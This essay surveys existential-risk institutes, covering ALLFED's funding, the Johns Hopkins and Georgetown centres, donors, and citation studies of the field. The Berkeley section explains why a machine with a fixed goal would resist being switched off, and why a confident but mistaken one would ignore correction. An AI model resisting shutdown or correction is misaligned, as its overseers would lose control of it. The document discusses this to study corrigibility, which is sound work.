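change = 1 − (countries in both the old and new group ÷ countries in either)

The result is 0 if the group stays the same and 1 if it is completely different. If a group of ten keeps five members and gains five new ones, the change is 1 − 5/15, or about 0.67. For wheat, the partners of nearly half of all countries changed after the loss of sunlight, but most groups stayed much the same after the loss of industry. Such changes matter because ports and railways serve existing partners, and countries cannot quickly rebuild them for new ones.

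The amount of soot mattered more than which countries had fought. Removing India and Pakistan, or the United States and Russia, from the network made little further difference to imports. At 150 million tonnes of soot, food imports almost ceased in most countries, and even at 5 million tonnes, some countries lost half their imported maize. A government that stopped a nuclear war from growing would therefore protect people far from the fighting.

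The rule about exports probably understates how far they would fall. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes, eats 50 and exports 50. If its harvest falls to 70 tonnes and it feeds its own people first, it has 20 left to export, so its exports fall by 60 per cent instead of 30. Jehn and colleagues expect export bans and call their results a minimum, unless people adopt new foods. Some errors overstate the losses, since farmers could switch to hardier winter wheat.

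The finding that both disasters would be terrible for trade is more secure than the ranking of the two. The model leaves out the fuel and machinery that move grain, so a loss of industry could prove worse than a loss of sunlight. The study's most useful result is that each disaster puts different countries at greatest risk, so one emergency plan will not suit every country.

### Who pays for ALLFED

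ALLFED's income fell from $2.5 million in 2023 to about $500,000 in 2024, when it spent just over $1 million, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Allfed Institute*. For years, most of its money had come from one funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that the fund was moving towards AI safety and would give far less. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025) asked for $800,000 to avoid halving the budget. Denkenberger argued that AI could help cause a nuclear war or a collapse of infrastructure, so preparing food supplies would also protect people from AI.

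Despite the appeal, ALLFED halved its budget and reduced its team in June 2025. It had about $1.8 million in net assets at the end of 2024, equal to some 21 months of spending at that year's rate, so "emergency" seems too strong. But some of that money may already have been committed, and an organisation that avoids cuts by spending its reserves may have to close later. Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the university work at Oxford and Stanford, has never funded ALLFED and gave no direct reason.

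### What independence gains and costs

An independent institute has no faculty that can freeze its hiring, as Oxford's did to the Future of Humanity Institute. Baum could turn GCRI's work towards democracy without persuading a department that the subject belonged there. ALLFED lets volunteers work from any country and largely choose their own hours, and some of its long-standing core staff began as volunteers.

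An independent institute still has administrative work to do. ALLFED has to run its own accounts, board and pay policy, and it adopted a gender equality plan, which many European funders require. This may still be cheaper than paying a university's overheads. ALLFED submitted 16 papers in 2024, about one for every $64,000 it spent, and it also advised governments. But the $64,000 doesn't account for unpaid work, including that of Denkenberger, who took no salary from the charity from 2022 to 2024.

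Both institutes also have ties to universities, which give them some of the standing that their own names lack. Denkenberger has a university post, and GCRI's *People* lists Baum as a research affiliate of Cambridge's centre. Lacking a host university has not stopped either institute from publishing, and ALLFED counts four people associated with it among the field's ten most prolific authors.

The lack of students is harder to make up for. GCRI's 23 advisory conversations and three fellowships are useful, but Cambridge's master's degree teaches about 30 people for a year and gives them a qualification that employers recognise. Volunteers at ALLFED may learn more by doing real research, though only those who can afford to work unpaid can stay long.

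Like independent institutes, the programmes at Chicago and Stanford depend on a few donors. But a professor with a permanent post keeps a salary when a grant ends and can apply again the next year, while ALLFED had to cut its team within months.

ALLFED, whose team is spread over 28 countries, already does part of what institutes in more countries might do. It has helped the governments of Britain and Argentina prepare for food shocks, and ALLFED (2023) sought money to expand its policy work in Australia. But a few part-time researchers or volunteers in a country are not a lasting institution, and officials may lose their contact when one person leaves. In Japan, ALLFED reached policymakers through the University of Tokyo, which suggests that an established local institution can provide access that a scattered team cannot.

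ALLFED's funding was also far less dispersed than its people. When one funder changed its priorities, the budget for work in every country was halved at once, which would not happen to national institutes that each had their own donors. ALLFED has a separate British charity with three trustees and an executive director, but ALLFED UK (2025) reported that it was still waiting for funding and had not begun any activities.

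## American university centres that study one hazard

Most existential-risk centres at American universities study one hazard or one family of technologies. The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins works on pandemics, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley on how to make AI safe, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown on how AI affects national security. Johns Hopkins and Georgetown have each received tens of millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy for this work.

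### Johns Hopkins and catastrophic pandemics

D. A. Henderson, the physician who led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded the Johns Hopkins centre in 1998 as the Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies. No other academic centre then focused on biosecurity policy, according to the encyclopedia entry *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*. The centre's researchers studied how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons and how hospitals and governments could prepare. It now also covers natural epidemics, risky laboratory research and new technologies such as synthetic biology.

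Open Philanthropy had given the centre more than $40 million by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*. The Center for Health Security's *Who We Are* lists the same funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, among its funders and partners, along with the World Health Organization, the Gates Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation.

The centre is best known for exercises in which experienced officials play national leaders during an imaginary outbreak. In Dark Winter, held in June 2001, they had to respond to a smallpox attack on the United States. The Center for Health Security's *Our History* calls the exercise "highly influential" in the government's decision to buy a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine. That is plausible, but the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists a few months later would have given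 the government a strong reason to buy vaccine even without the exercise.

The centre also claims to have contributed to the debate that led the US government to pause funding for experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. Lipsitch and Smith argued about such research at Cambridge's first seminar. The pause is a more concrete result than most existential-risk institutes can show, though many scientists outside Johns Hopkins had also campaigned for it.

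In 2017 Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the centre published a working definition of a "global catastrophic biological risk". It has four parts:

1. The cause is a biological agent, whether it emerged naturally, escaped from a laboratory or came from an attacker.
2. The resulting disaster could be sudden, extraordinary and widespread.
3. Governments and private companies could not control it even if they combined their efforts.
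4. If it continued unchecked, it would cause great suffering and loss of life, and lasting damage to governments, economies, international relations or security.

The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, unlike those of other researchers, who use thresholds of a tenth or a quarter of humanity. This suits people who have to act early, because in the first weeks of an outbreak nobody knows how many will die, but officials may be able to tell that they are losing control. The third part makes the category depend on preparation as well as the pathogen, since smallpox is easier to control in a country with a vaccine stockpile.

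However, two careful people can apply the definition and disagree. COVID-19, the worst pandemic in a century, arguably qualifies because it spread beyond the control of most governments in 2020 and did lasting economic damage. But it killed far less than 1 per cent of the world's population, and Sundaram and Mani state that it was not a global catastrophic risk. The definition is therefore of limited use for classifying past events, though it is more useful for helping planners decide what to prepare for.

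The centre tested some of those preparations in 2018 with Clade X, which it describes as the first major public exercise about the political decisions such an event would force on leaders. It also runs an international training fellowship and the journal *Health Security*. By 2026 it was a World Health Organization collaborating centre, which gave it a formal link to health officials. No general institute has an equivalent link in its own field.

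### Berkeley and machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. CHAI mainly studies how to build machines that reliably do what people want, even when people cannot state exactly what that is.

Engineers have traditionally given a machine a fixed goal. Such a machine, if capable, has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Russell and colleagues instead proposed a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what they are and treats what people do as evidence. Longterm Wiki says that in the resulting theory, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, this uncertainty gives the machine a natural incentive to defer to people.

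To see where that incentive comes from, suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. It assigns a 60 per cent chance to its owner being pleased, which is worth 10 points, and a 40 per cent chance to the owner being upset, which is worth minus 10 points. The owner knows which is true and can switch the robot off.

| What the robot does | Owner wants the papers gone (60%) | Owner wants to keep them (40%) | Expected value |
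|---|---|---|---|
| Throws them out at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announces its plan and lets the owner stop it | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best if it leaves the switch in the owner's hands, although nobody has programmed it to obey. If the owner reaches for the switch, the robot learns that its plan was bad. A robot already certain about its plan would gain nothing from asking. Acting and asking would each be worth 10 points, so even a slight delay would make acting better.

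People also make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, then:

value of asking = 6 × (1 − *e*) − 4 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Acting at once is worth 2, and asking is worth more than that as long as *e* is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer if its owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of itself would therefore defer only to an owner who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time.

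The design's main weakness is that it relies on the machine being uncertain about what people want. As the machine learns, it becomes more certain and has less reason to accept correction. That does little harm if it has learned the right preferences, but a machine that is confident and wrong will ignore the person trying to stop it. Designers could give it such a wide range of possible preferences that it never becomes certain, but nobody knows how to write down a range that is sure to include what people value.

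The theory also does not closely match the AI systems that companies now sell. A language model does not keep a list of possible human preferences with a probability for each, so its makers cannot simply increase its uncertainty about what people want. Russell's proposal explains clearly why a safe machine should accept being switched off, but it does not give a method for building one from current models.

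CHAI's own programme has broadened accordingly. It invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), held in California in June. One of the 15 suggested poster topics combined human-AI collaboration with assistance games, the wider family of models to which Russell's proposal belongs. Others included the safety of language models, mathematical proofs that software behaves correctly, and AI governance. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. This rule probably helped company employees speak freely, but it makes the meeting's influence hard for outsiders to judge.

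### Georgetown and AI that does AI research

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in January 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, to spend over five years. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) explains the grant. The funder thought security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents or arms races, and hoped CSET would give them better advice. It also warned that too little might be known about advanced AI for anyone to advise on it, and that attention from a security think tank might bring harmful regulation too early. If Matheny left, the funder would have to reconsider its support.

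Matheny did leave, and Dewey Murdick was director by 2021. Open Philanthropy nevertheless increased its grants that year, bringing CSET's funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million, according to CSET. The centre already had over 50 full-time staff, and its size has changed little since. CSET's *Our Team* listed 56 people in July 2026, including seven affiliates or non-resident fellows. Helen Toner, one of the founding team, succeeded Murdick in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025).

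*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), one of CSET's main studies under Toner, is about what would happen if AI took over the work of improving AI. It reports on a closed workshop of AI researchers, forecasters, officials and company employees in July 2025. AI companies were already using their best models, often before release, to develop the next ones. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to create about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

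Toner and colleagues give two reasons to worry. If AI does more of the research, people will understand and check less of it. If research also speeds up, companies and governments will have less time to notice dangerous abilities and respond. But the participants disagreed about how far the process would go, and the authors found that they often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how research works:

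| Model | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next | Progress becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times faster, and people drop out of the process |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share, but each further improvement is harder to find | Progress levels off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks but cannot do others | The remaining human tasks limit the pace |
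| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do | Progress may be fast, but people remain central |

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*]

Here *p* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. If AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, the whole process goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the process would be only five times faster, because people would still need as long as before for the other 20 per cent. Those who expect an explosion think that AI will soon do that 20 per cent as well, while those who favour the expanding pie think that new human tasks will take its place.

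Toner and colleagues doubt that researchers can settle the matter by watching what AI can do, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools. When models mastered a new task, the second group saw momentum, while the first replied that the task had been unusually easy to describe and mark. Firm evidence of an explosion might therefore arrive only when the explosion was well under way.

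They still recommend collecting better evidence. The most useful signs include the length and "messiness" of the tasks AI can handle. A messy task has vague instructions and no clear test of success. They would also track the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release. Governments could ask companies for this information and protect employees who reveal dangers. But strict disclosure laws could backfire, because company lawyers might then stop staff from sharing information informally.

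The report is more useful as a description of the disagreement than as evidence for any of the four models, because a workshop of invited experts cannot show which model is right and outsiders cannot check anecdotes from a private meeting. Its authors include people from Microsoft and from groups that expect very rapid progress. Workshop participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and that governments should prepare for one.

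CSET entered 2026 with a wider range of donors. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Craig Falls and Google.org as the largest, with at least $1 million each, and smaller gifts from Apple and the chipmaker Nvidia. It does not list Open Philanthropy among that year's donors, though earlier grants may still have been paying for some of the work. Money from technology companies is a possible conflict of interest for a centre that studies chips and AI regulation, but Nvidia gave under $15,000, too little to matter much to a centre with a staff of about 50.

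### Four bodies at the edge of the subject

Existential risk is a much smaller part of the work at Los Angeles, Princeton, Rutgers and MIT, although Sundaram and Mani list it as a focus of bodies at all four. The Garrick Institute in Los Angeles develops ways to calculate how complicated systems such as nuclear power stations might fail. The same methods can describe a global catastrophe, as GCRI's fault tree for nuclear war did, but engineers mostly need them for much smaller accidents. The Rutgers centre studies the ethics of population health, where pandemics raise hard questions whether or not they threaten civilisation. MIT's former programme modelled climate change and its effects on the economy. Princeton's group came closest to the subject with its work on linked systems. These bodies supply methods and data that existential-risk researchers can use, but their main questions would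 be much the same if the field did not exist.

### Whether to specialise

A centre with a narrow subject can collect its own evidence. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) investigated who supplies AI to the Chinese military. They gathered 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024, used language models to extract the winner of each, and checked a sample by hand. They looked up the 338 organisations that had won at least two. State-owned companies and research institutes with old military ties were still the leading suppliers, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those had started after 2010. The United States had imposed sanctions on very few of them, so restrictions on the established suppliers would miss most of the newcomers.

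The data exclude secret contracts, and some companies may hide their links to the state. The contracts with a published price totalled only $535.5 million, a tiny part of China's military budget. Even these limited findings required data scientists and people who read Chinese, whom Cambridge's much smaller centre could hardly have spared.

Specialised centres also find it easier to get government officials to listen, since officials are usually responsible for one problem at a time. CSET reports that the study of Chinese contracts informed congressional oversight of chip exports. In April 2026 Toner testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*. Health officials have similarly listened to Johns Hopkins for more than 20 years.

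Access to officials can pull a centre towards the questions they already ask. Open Philanthropy founded CSET partly to counter an obsession with technological superiority, yet the centre called its first spring symposium, in 2025, "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". The study of Chinese suppliers could help the United States slow a rival's military AI or encourage both countries to race harder, and it is not obvious that either result would make a catastrophe less likely. Still, CSET has not simply adopted officials' assumptions. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* warns that winning an AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit, and officials may take that warning more seriously from a security think tank than from a philosopher.

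Amadae argues for general institutes on the grounds that one measure can protect people from several dangers. This argument works well for food shortages after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, since a plan to move cold-tolerant crops would help after either. That plan would do little about the heat and drought of climate change, which Amadae also mentions, though food reserves and agreements to keep trade open would help in all three cases. The argument is therefore strongest for measures that deal with a shared consequence and much weaker for prevention, because a measure that prevented an eruption would not prevent a war.

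Centres that study one hazard also find measures that help against others. The Johns Hopkins centre says that two reports it wrote on preparing hospitals became the basis for federal grant guidance. A hospital that can take in a sudden rush of patients is useful in an epidemic, an earthquake or a war. The centre also published advice for city leaders on preparing for nuclear fallout, which is well outside its usual subject.

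Holz is right that the danger from AI usually comes from AI combined with something else, but this is weaker evidence that the field needs general institutes. CSET has a biotechnology team, and in 2025 it helped run a workshop with a biosecurity centre at Texas A&M University on using AI to detect outbreaks. The biosecurity centre at Johns Hopkins also studies how AI might affect biological weapons. Two specialised centres, or one with a second team, can examine a combination of two hazards once someone notices that it matters.

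Centres that study one hazard are less likely than general institutes to notice when protection against one danger increases another. Rees told Physics Today that his worst fears include a pathogen made by one person in a laboratory, and that he did not know how to remove this risk "without intrusive surveillance". A biosecurity centre would ask how well surveillance prevents attacks. It has less reason to ask whether the same system could help a future dictatorship stay in power for ever, which Bostrom and Ord would count as an existential catastrophe in its own right. A general institute covers both dangers. A small staff could raise the question, but they would need the specialists' knowledge of laboratories and AI to answer it.

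## How the British and American institutes are connected

A general institute too small to employ every kind of specialist can borrow some from other institutes. This is easier in Britain and the United States than elsewhere, because many of the people who study existential risk there have worked together or taken money from the same donors. Oxford's and Cambridge's institutes shared staff and ran projects together, but the large centres at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins are connected to them mainly through a shared funder, Open Philanthropy.

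### People who worked at several institutes

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was the administrator of Bostrom's institute at Oxford when he helped create Cambridge's centre in 2012. Sandberg credits him with making the centre a reality, and says he worked on the bus between the two cities. Ó hÉigeartaigh became the centre's first executive director and helped develop the proposal for a second Cambridge centre, on AI. In 2025 he was one of twelve people who advised Jaan Tallinn, a founder of the first Cambridge centre, on how to give away $34 million.

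Sandberg calls the Oxford and Cambridge institutes "sibling institutes" that shared a subject but approached it differently. In 2021 researchers from both contributed to *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could withstand extreme risks, which a government minister mentioned favourably in a speech. Sandberg also co-wrote the Cambridge paper on systemic risk, which came out a year after his own institute closed.

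Board seats, advisory posts and talks connect more of these institutes. Sandberg joined ALLFED's board, and Baum of GCRI is an affiliate of Cambridge's centre. Stephen Hawking, an adviser to the Cambridge centre, spoke at the launch of the AI centre in 2016. Stuart Russell gave the main speech at a conference on AI that Bostrom's institute hosted in 2013, three years before he founded his own centre at Berkeley.

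The single-hazard centres have fewer of these ties to the field, but some of their staff came from within it. Jason Matheny, the first director of Georgetown's centre, wrote a paper in 2007 arguing that reducing existential risk should be a global priority. This was long before Open Philanthropy paid him to advise security officials.

### The donors they share

The same few donors appear in the accounts of many institutes. The amounts below cover different years and are not complete totals.

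| Donor | Where its money has gone | Largest known amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Georgetown, Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Berkeley, Stanford and Chicago | Over $100 million to Georgetown's centre, over $40 million to Johns Hopkins's and about £15 million to Bostrom's institute |
| Jaan Tallinn, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | ALLFED, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and groups started by former Oxford staff | $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025 |
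| Future of Life Institute | Oxford, Cambridge and Chicago | $1.8 million to Oxford researchers in 2015 |
| Leverhulme Trust | Cambridge, with three partner universities | £10 million over ten years from 2016 |

Open Philanthropy has spent far more than the other donors, and most of its money went to centres that each study a single hazard. Georgetown and Johns Hopkins together received more than $140 million, while the general programmes at Chicago and Stanford are known to have received only about $2.2 million. Cambridge's centre depends less on these donors, since the funders it has acknowledged are mostly other charities and the British state.

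Funding also helped create the ties between people. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13.4 million for Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The largest parts were for a training programme and for hiring in biosecurity and AI governance. Many of the young researchers it funded later moved to other organisations, so the grant probably strengthened several institutes.

The Future of Life Institute has both given and received funding. Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark were among its founders in 2014, according to Longterm Wiki. In January 2015 it held an AI conference in Puerto Rico, which CSER helped to organise. Elon Musk then supported a $10 million grants programme, which paid for the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint project of Oxford and Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute received $626,000 from Open Philanthropy between 2017 and 2020. It has since funded Chicago's laboratory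 and, according to its *2022 Grants*, an AI policy programme at Berkeley.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which Sundaram and Mani list among independent research institutes and think tanks, also receives donations for other groups. Tallinn's 2025 grants included $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab and $369,000 for the ILINA Program, both paid through the Initiative, and $141,000 for the Initiative's own work with a cybersecurity centre at Berkeley. This arrangement lets a small group take donations without setting up its own charity or waiting for a university to process the money.

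### How Tallinn's fund divided $34 million

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not simply vote on applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains its method, the "S-Process", where S stands for simulation:

1. Each evaluator states how much good successive amounts of money would do at each organisation. The first $100,000 might be very useful and the next $100,000 much less so.
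2. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their figures.
3. Tallinn states in a similar way how much he values following each evaluator's judgement.
4. Software uses all these figures to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn can then adjust the results.

One advantage of this method is that a few enthusiastic evaluators can support an organisation that the others would not fund. In 2025 the main group had six evaluators, and two smaller groups, one concerned with fairness and the other with freedom, had three each. The evaluators recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and all but $46,000 came from the freedom group. Two of the institute's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were in the main group, so they do not seem to have steered much money towards it.

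ALLFED's $30,000 also came entirely from the freedom group. It was less than the $40,000 the fund had already advanced, and very small compared with the just over $1 million ALLFED had spent the year before. Groups with roots in Bostrom's institute did better. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had left Oxford in 2021, could receive up to $756,000. Most of that was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The fund uses these pledges to make organisations less dependent on it, and they made up nearly $10 million of the round.

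In *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a writer on the EA Forum sorted the 89 recipients by subject. Some work on more than one, so the writer calculated a low and a high figure for each subject and took the average:

| Subject | Best estimate | Range | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | $28.2–30.6 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | $2.3–2.9 million | 7% |
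| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.16 million | $0.03–0.29 million | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $2.1 million | $1.3–2.9 million | 6% |

The categories are one person's judgement, but even the low estimate puts AI's share at 82 per cent. The writer thought earlier rounds had been more varied, with more money for nuclear risk and resilience to many kinds of disaster. Some organisations had also changed subject themselves, so the fund's choice of recipients only partly explains the shift.

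Florian Jehn, a researcher at ALLFED, called his own study of the field "a bit like a requiem" for it. In comments on a summary of the study, he warned that if AI proved less dangerous than funders feared, most institutes working on other risks might have closed by the time the funders found out (FJehn 2025, *The state of global catastrophic risk research*). ALLFED was cutting its programmes for lack of money, so Jehn was not a neutral observer, but its accounts support his description of what was happening.

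A large share for AI may be justified. By Ord's estimates, AI accounts for roughly 60 per cent of this century's existential risk. Donors should also consider where extra money would do the most good, which may not match each danger's share of the risk. But that favours ALLFED too, because a few hundred thousand dollars would make a large difference to a small organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, including $2 million to $4 million in a new round for climate change.

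In 2022 the field briefly had another large donor, Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which promised more than $100 million to longtermist and related projects but left many of those grants unpaid when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November. How much the British and American institutes lost is unclear, but the collapse made longtermist organisations more dependent on Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. When Tallinn's fund shifted its grants towards AI two years later, ALLFED had fewer other donors to ask.

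### A centre shared by four universities

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was an attempt to build a joint institution on these personal ties. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years to study the opportunities and dangers of AI. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) describes a plan for Huw Price and the computer scientist Zoubin Ghahramani to lead the centre from Cambridge, with branches led by Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Russell at Berkeley.

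Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the proposal at Cambridge's existing centre, but the new centre would have a broader subject, covering autonomous weapons and other near-term problems as well as machines more intelligent than people. He expected about ten new postdoctoral posts. He hoped ten years of funding would persuade talented researchers that they could make a lasting career in the subject. He also hoped the centre would find more permanent funding before the grant ran out.

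The centre opened in October 2016. A few years later it had ten projects, most of which involved more than one university or an outside partner (Price, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*). Some researchers worked on how to make AI follow human values, while others studied democracy or the stories people tell about intelligent machines. The partners shared a grant and employed researchers on common projects, so they worked together more closely than they would have by writing occasional joint papers.

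The ten-year core grant ended in October 2026, and it is unclear what has replaced it. The University of Cambridge asks for donations and corporate partnerships on its fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. The page lists branches at Imperial and Berkeley but not at Oxford, although Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy still names Oxford as a partner. Bostrom's institute closed in 2024, which may explain the difference.

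The centre has survived and now belongs to the same Cambridge institute as CSER, and its new executive director, Rachel Adams, founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*. Its research now also covers feminist AI, consciousness and the environment, so existential risk is only one of its many interests. The grant paid for ten years of stable work and gave Cambridge a second centre, but the partnership between the four universities looks weaker than when it began.

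### Papers that cite the same works

Citations can show ties between researchers who have never met. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) looks for these ties with bibliographic coupling, which counts two papers as similar when they cite the same works. Researchers whose papers share many references are probably taking part in the same discussion, even if neither paper cites the other.

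A reference that nearly everyone cites is weak evidence of similarity, so Jehn and colleagues gave it less weight:

strength added by a shared reference = 1 ÷ number of times the whole collection cites it

Suppose 200 papers cite Bostrom's 2002 article and only two cite a study of seaweed farming. A shared citation of the article adds 0.005 to the link between two papers, while a shared citation of the seaweed study adds 0.5. Without this weighting, a few famous works would make very different papers look alike.

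In July 2024 Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437 documents. About half shared too few references with the main body of work or had missing reference lists. Software sorted the rest into clusters. The researchers then read titles and abstracts and discarded clusters on other subjects, such as a patient's risk of dying from an illness. They also checked the unconnected documents by hand for important work. They kept ten clusters, and their map of the links between them covers 1,105 documents.

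The clusters are the field's founding texts, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and new biotechnologies. AI usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change for slightly less. The founding texts share more references with these two clusters than with any others. Research on food security grew directly out of the founding texts and became a separate cluster in 2015, but a small group of authors writes most of it.

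Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although it was one of the dangers that started the field. Researchers have studied it since 1945 and mostly cite one another, so they rarely use the field's newer terms or references. Nuclear war is much more prominent outside the field. Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the United Nations' digital library in which 69 per cent of mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war. A danger can therefore be important and well studied but barely connected to the institutes that study existential risk.

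Existential-risk research has grown from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Output fell in 2020, perhaps because many researchers turned to COVID-19. The field still has no journal of its own. Papers on its foundations often appear in *Futures* and papers on AI in *AI & Society*, so a researcher who reads only one of these will miss much of the work. The main conferences are at Stanford and Cambridge, which are hard to get to for people outside the United States and Britain.

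### Who writes the papers

Baum and Denkenberger have published the most. Many of the other prolific authors have also worked at GCRI, ALLFED, Cambridge's centre or Bostrom's institute. But Jehn and colleagues consider Bostrom, Ord and Milan Ćirković the most influential, based on citations.

About 75 per cent of authors are men, including all ten of the most prolific. The share is about 85 per cent in food security and much closer to half in research on pandemics and biotechnology. Jehn and colleagues estimated these shares with software that guesses gender from first names. The software misclassifies some people and leaves out those who are neither men nor women, but these errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

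Sundaram and Mani's simpler Scopus search also found that American and British authors dominate:

| | Jehn and colleagues | Sundaram and Mani |
|---|---|---|
| Documents found | 3,437 for either term | 455 for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk" |
| United States and Britain | About 60% | 64.8% |
| Other European countries | Substantial contribution from Germany | 38.8% |
| South and South-East Asia | Very little from outside rich countries | 3.6% |
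| South America | Very little from outside rich countries | 3.4% |
| Africa | Very little from outside rich countries | 1.1% |

Sundaram and Mani's percentages add up to more than 100, presumably because a paper with authors in Britain and Germany counts for both countries. If they also counted papers by British and American co-authors twice, the two countries' combined share is below 64.8 per cent. The African figure represents only five or six papers, so one productive research group could double it within a year or two.

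The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because both used the same search terms and Lalitha Sundaram worked on both. The larger study also came from within the network. Five of its nine authors were at ALLFED or Cambridge's centre, Baum and Denkenberger commented on drafts, and Open Philanthropy, which has never funded ALLFED as an organisation, paid for the study. None of this makes the figures wrong, and Jehn and colleagues published their data and code so that others could check the results.

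### What the counts leave out

Both searches used English terms, and Sundaram and Mani describe theirs as a crude analysis of English-language research. The searches could easily miss a paper in Japanese or Spanish unless it had an English summary that used one of the two phrases. Adding research in other languages would probably reduce the American and British share.

Neither study covers much of what researchers publish outside journals. A lot of technical work on AI safety appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and other researchers share reports or Google documents informally. Including this material might raise the American and British share, because many of the organisations that produce it are in those two countries. The missing research therefore does not bias the figures in only one direction.

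The most serious problem is that many people study the same dangers under other names. Researchers at the University of Helsinki, for example, have examined how global shocks could reduce harvests, which is very close to ALLFED's subject, but they do not describe this as research on global catastrophic risk. Even Jehn's paper on growing seaweed after a nuclear war was missing from the search results, because it used neither phrase. The 60 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the American and British share of the field its researchers call existential risk studies, but the two countries' share of all research that could help people survive a catastrophe may be much smaller.

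## Institutes founded or proposed in other countries

Universities in other countries have also tried to study threats to humanity as one subject, often under different names. Kyoto University opened a graduate school of human survivability in 2013 and still runs it. In 2017, academics in Canberra proposed a Centre for Human Survival, but it never opened.

### Canberra's plan for a Centre for Human Survival

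The Australian plan grew out of *Surviving the 21st Century* (2017), in which the science writer Julian Cribb described ten threats that people had created and could reduce. Five were largely environmental: ecosystem collapse, climate change, chemical pollution, resource shortages, and the growth of populations and cities. The others were hunger, pandemics, weapons of mass destruction, dangerous new technologies and self-delusion. Cribb belonged to the Emeritus Faculty of the Australian National University (ANU), an association of mostly retired academics. Bob Douglas, a retired epidemiologist, launched the book there in February 2017, and the two began to press the university for a research centre.

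Colin Butler, who trained in medicine and writes about population and health, described the plan that April in *A Centre for Human Survival at the Australian National University* (2017). A budget of $2 million a year, presumably in Australian dollars, would pay for a director, a deputy and about seven other staff, three of them administrators. The centre could also support up to five doctoral students at first. It would have been about the size of Cambridge's centre, whose first postdoctoral researchers had started less than two years earlier.

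Butler thought ANU's name and its location in the capital gave it a duty to lead. Politicians and journalists could easily dismiss warnings about human survival, but he expected them to find a centre at ANU harder to ignore. Huw Price had made much the same argument for Cambridge. Butler added that the southern hemisphere had no such centre.

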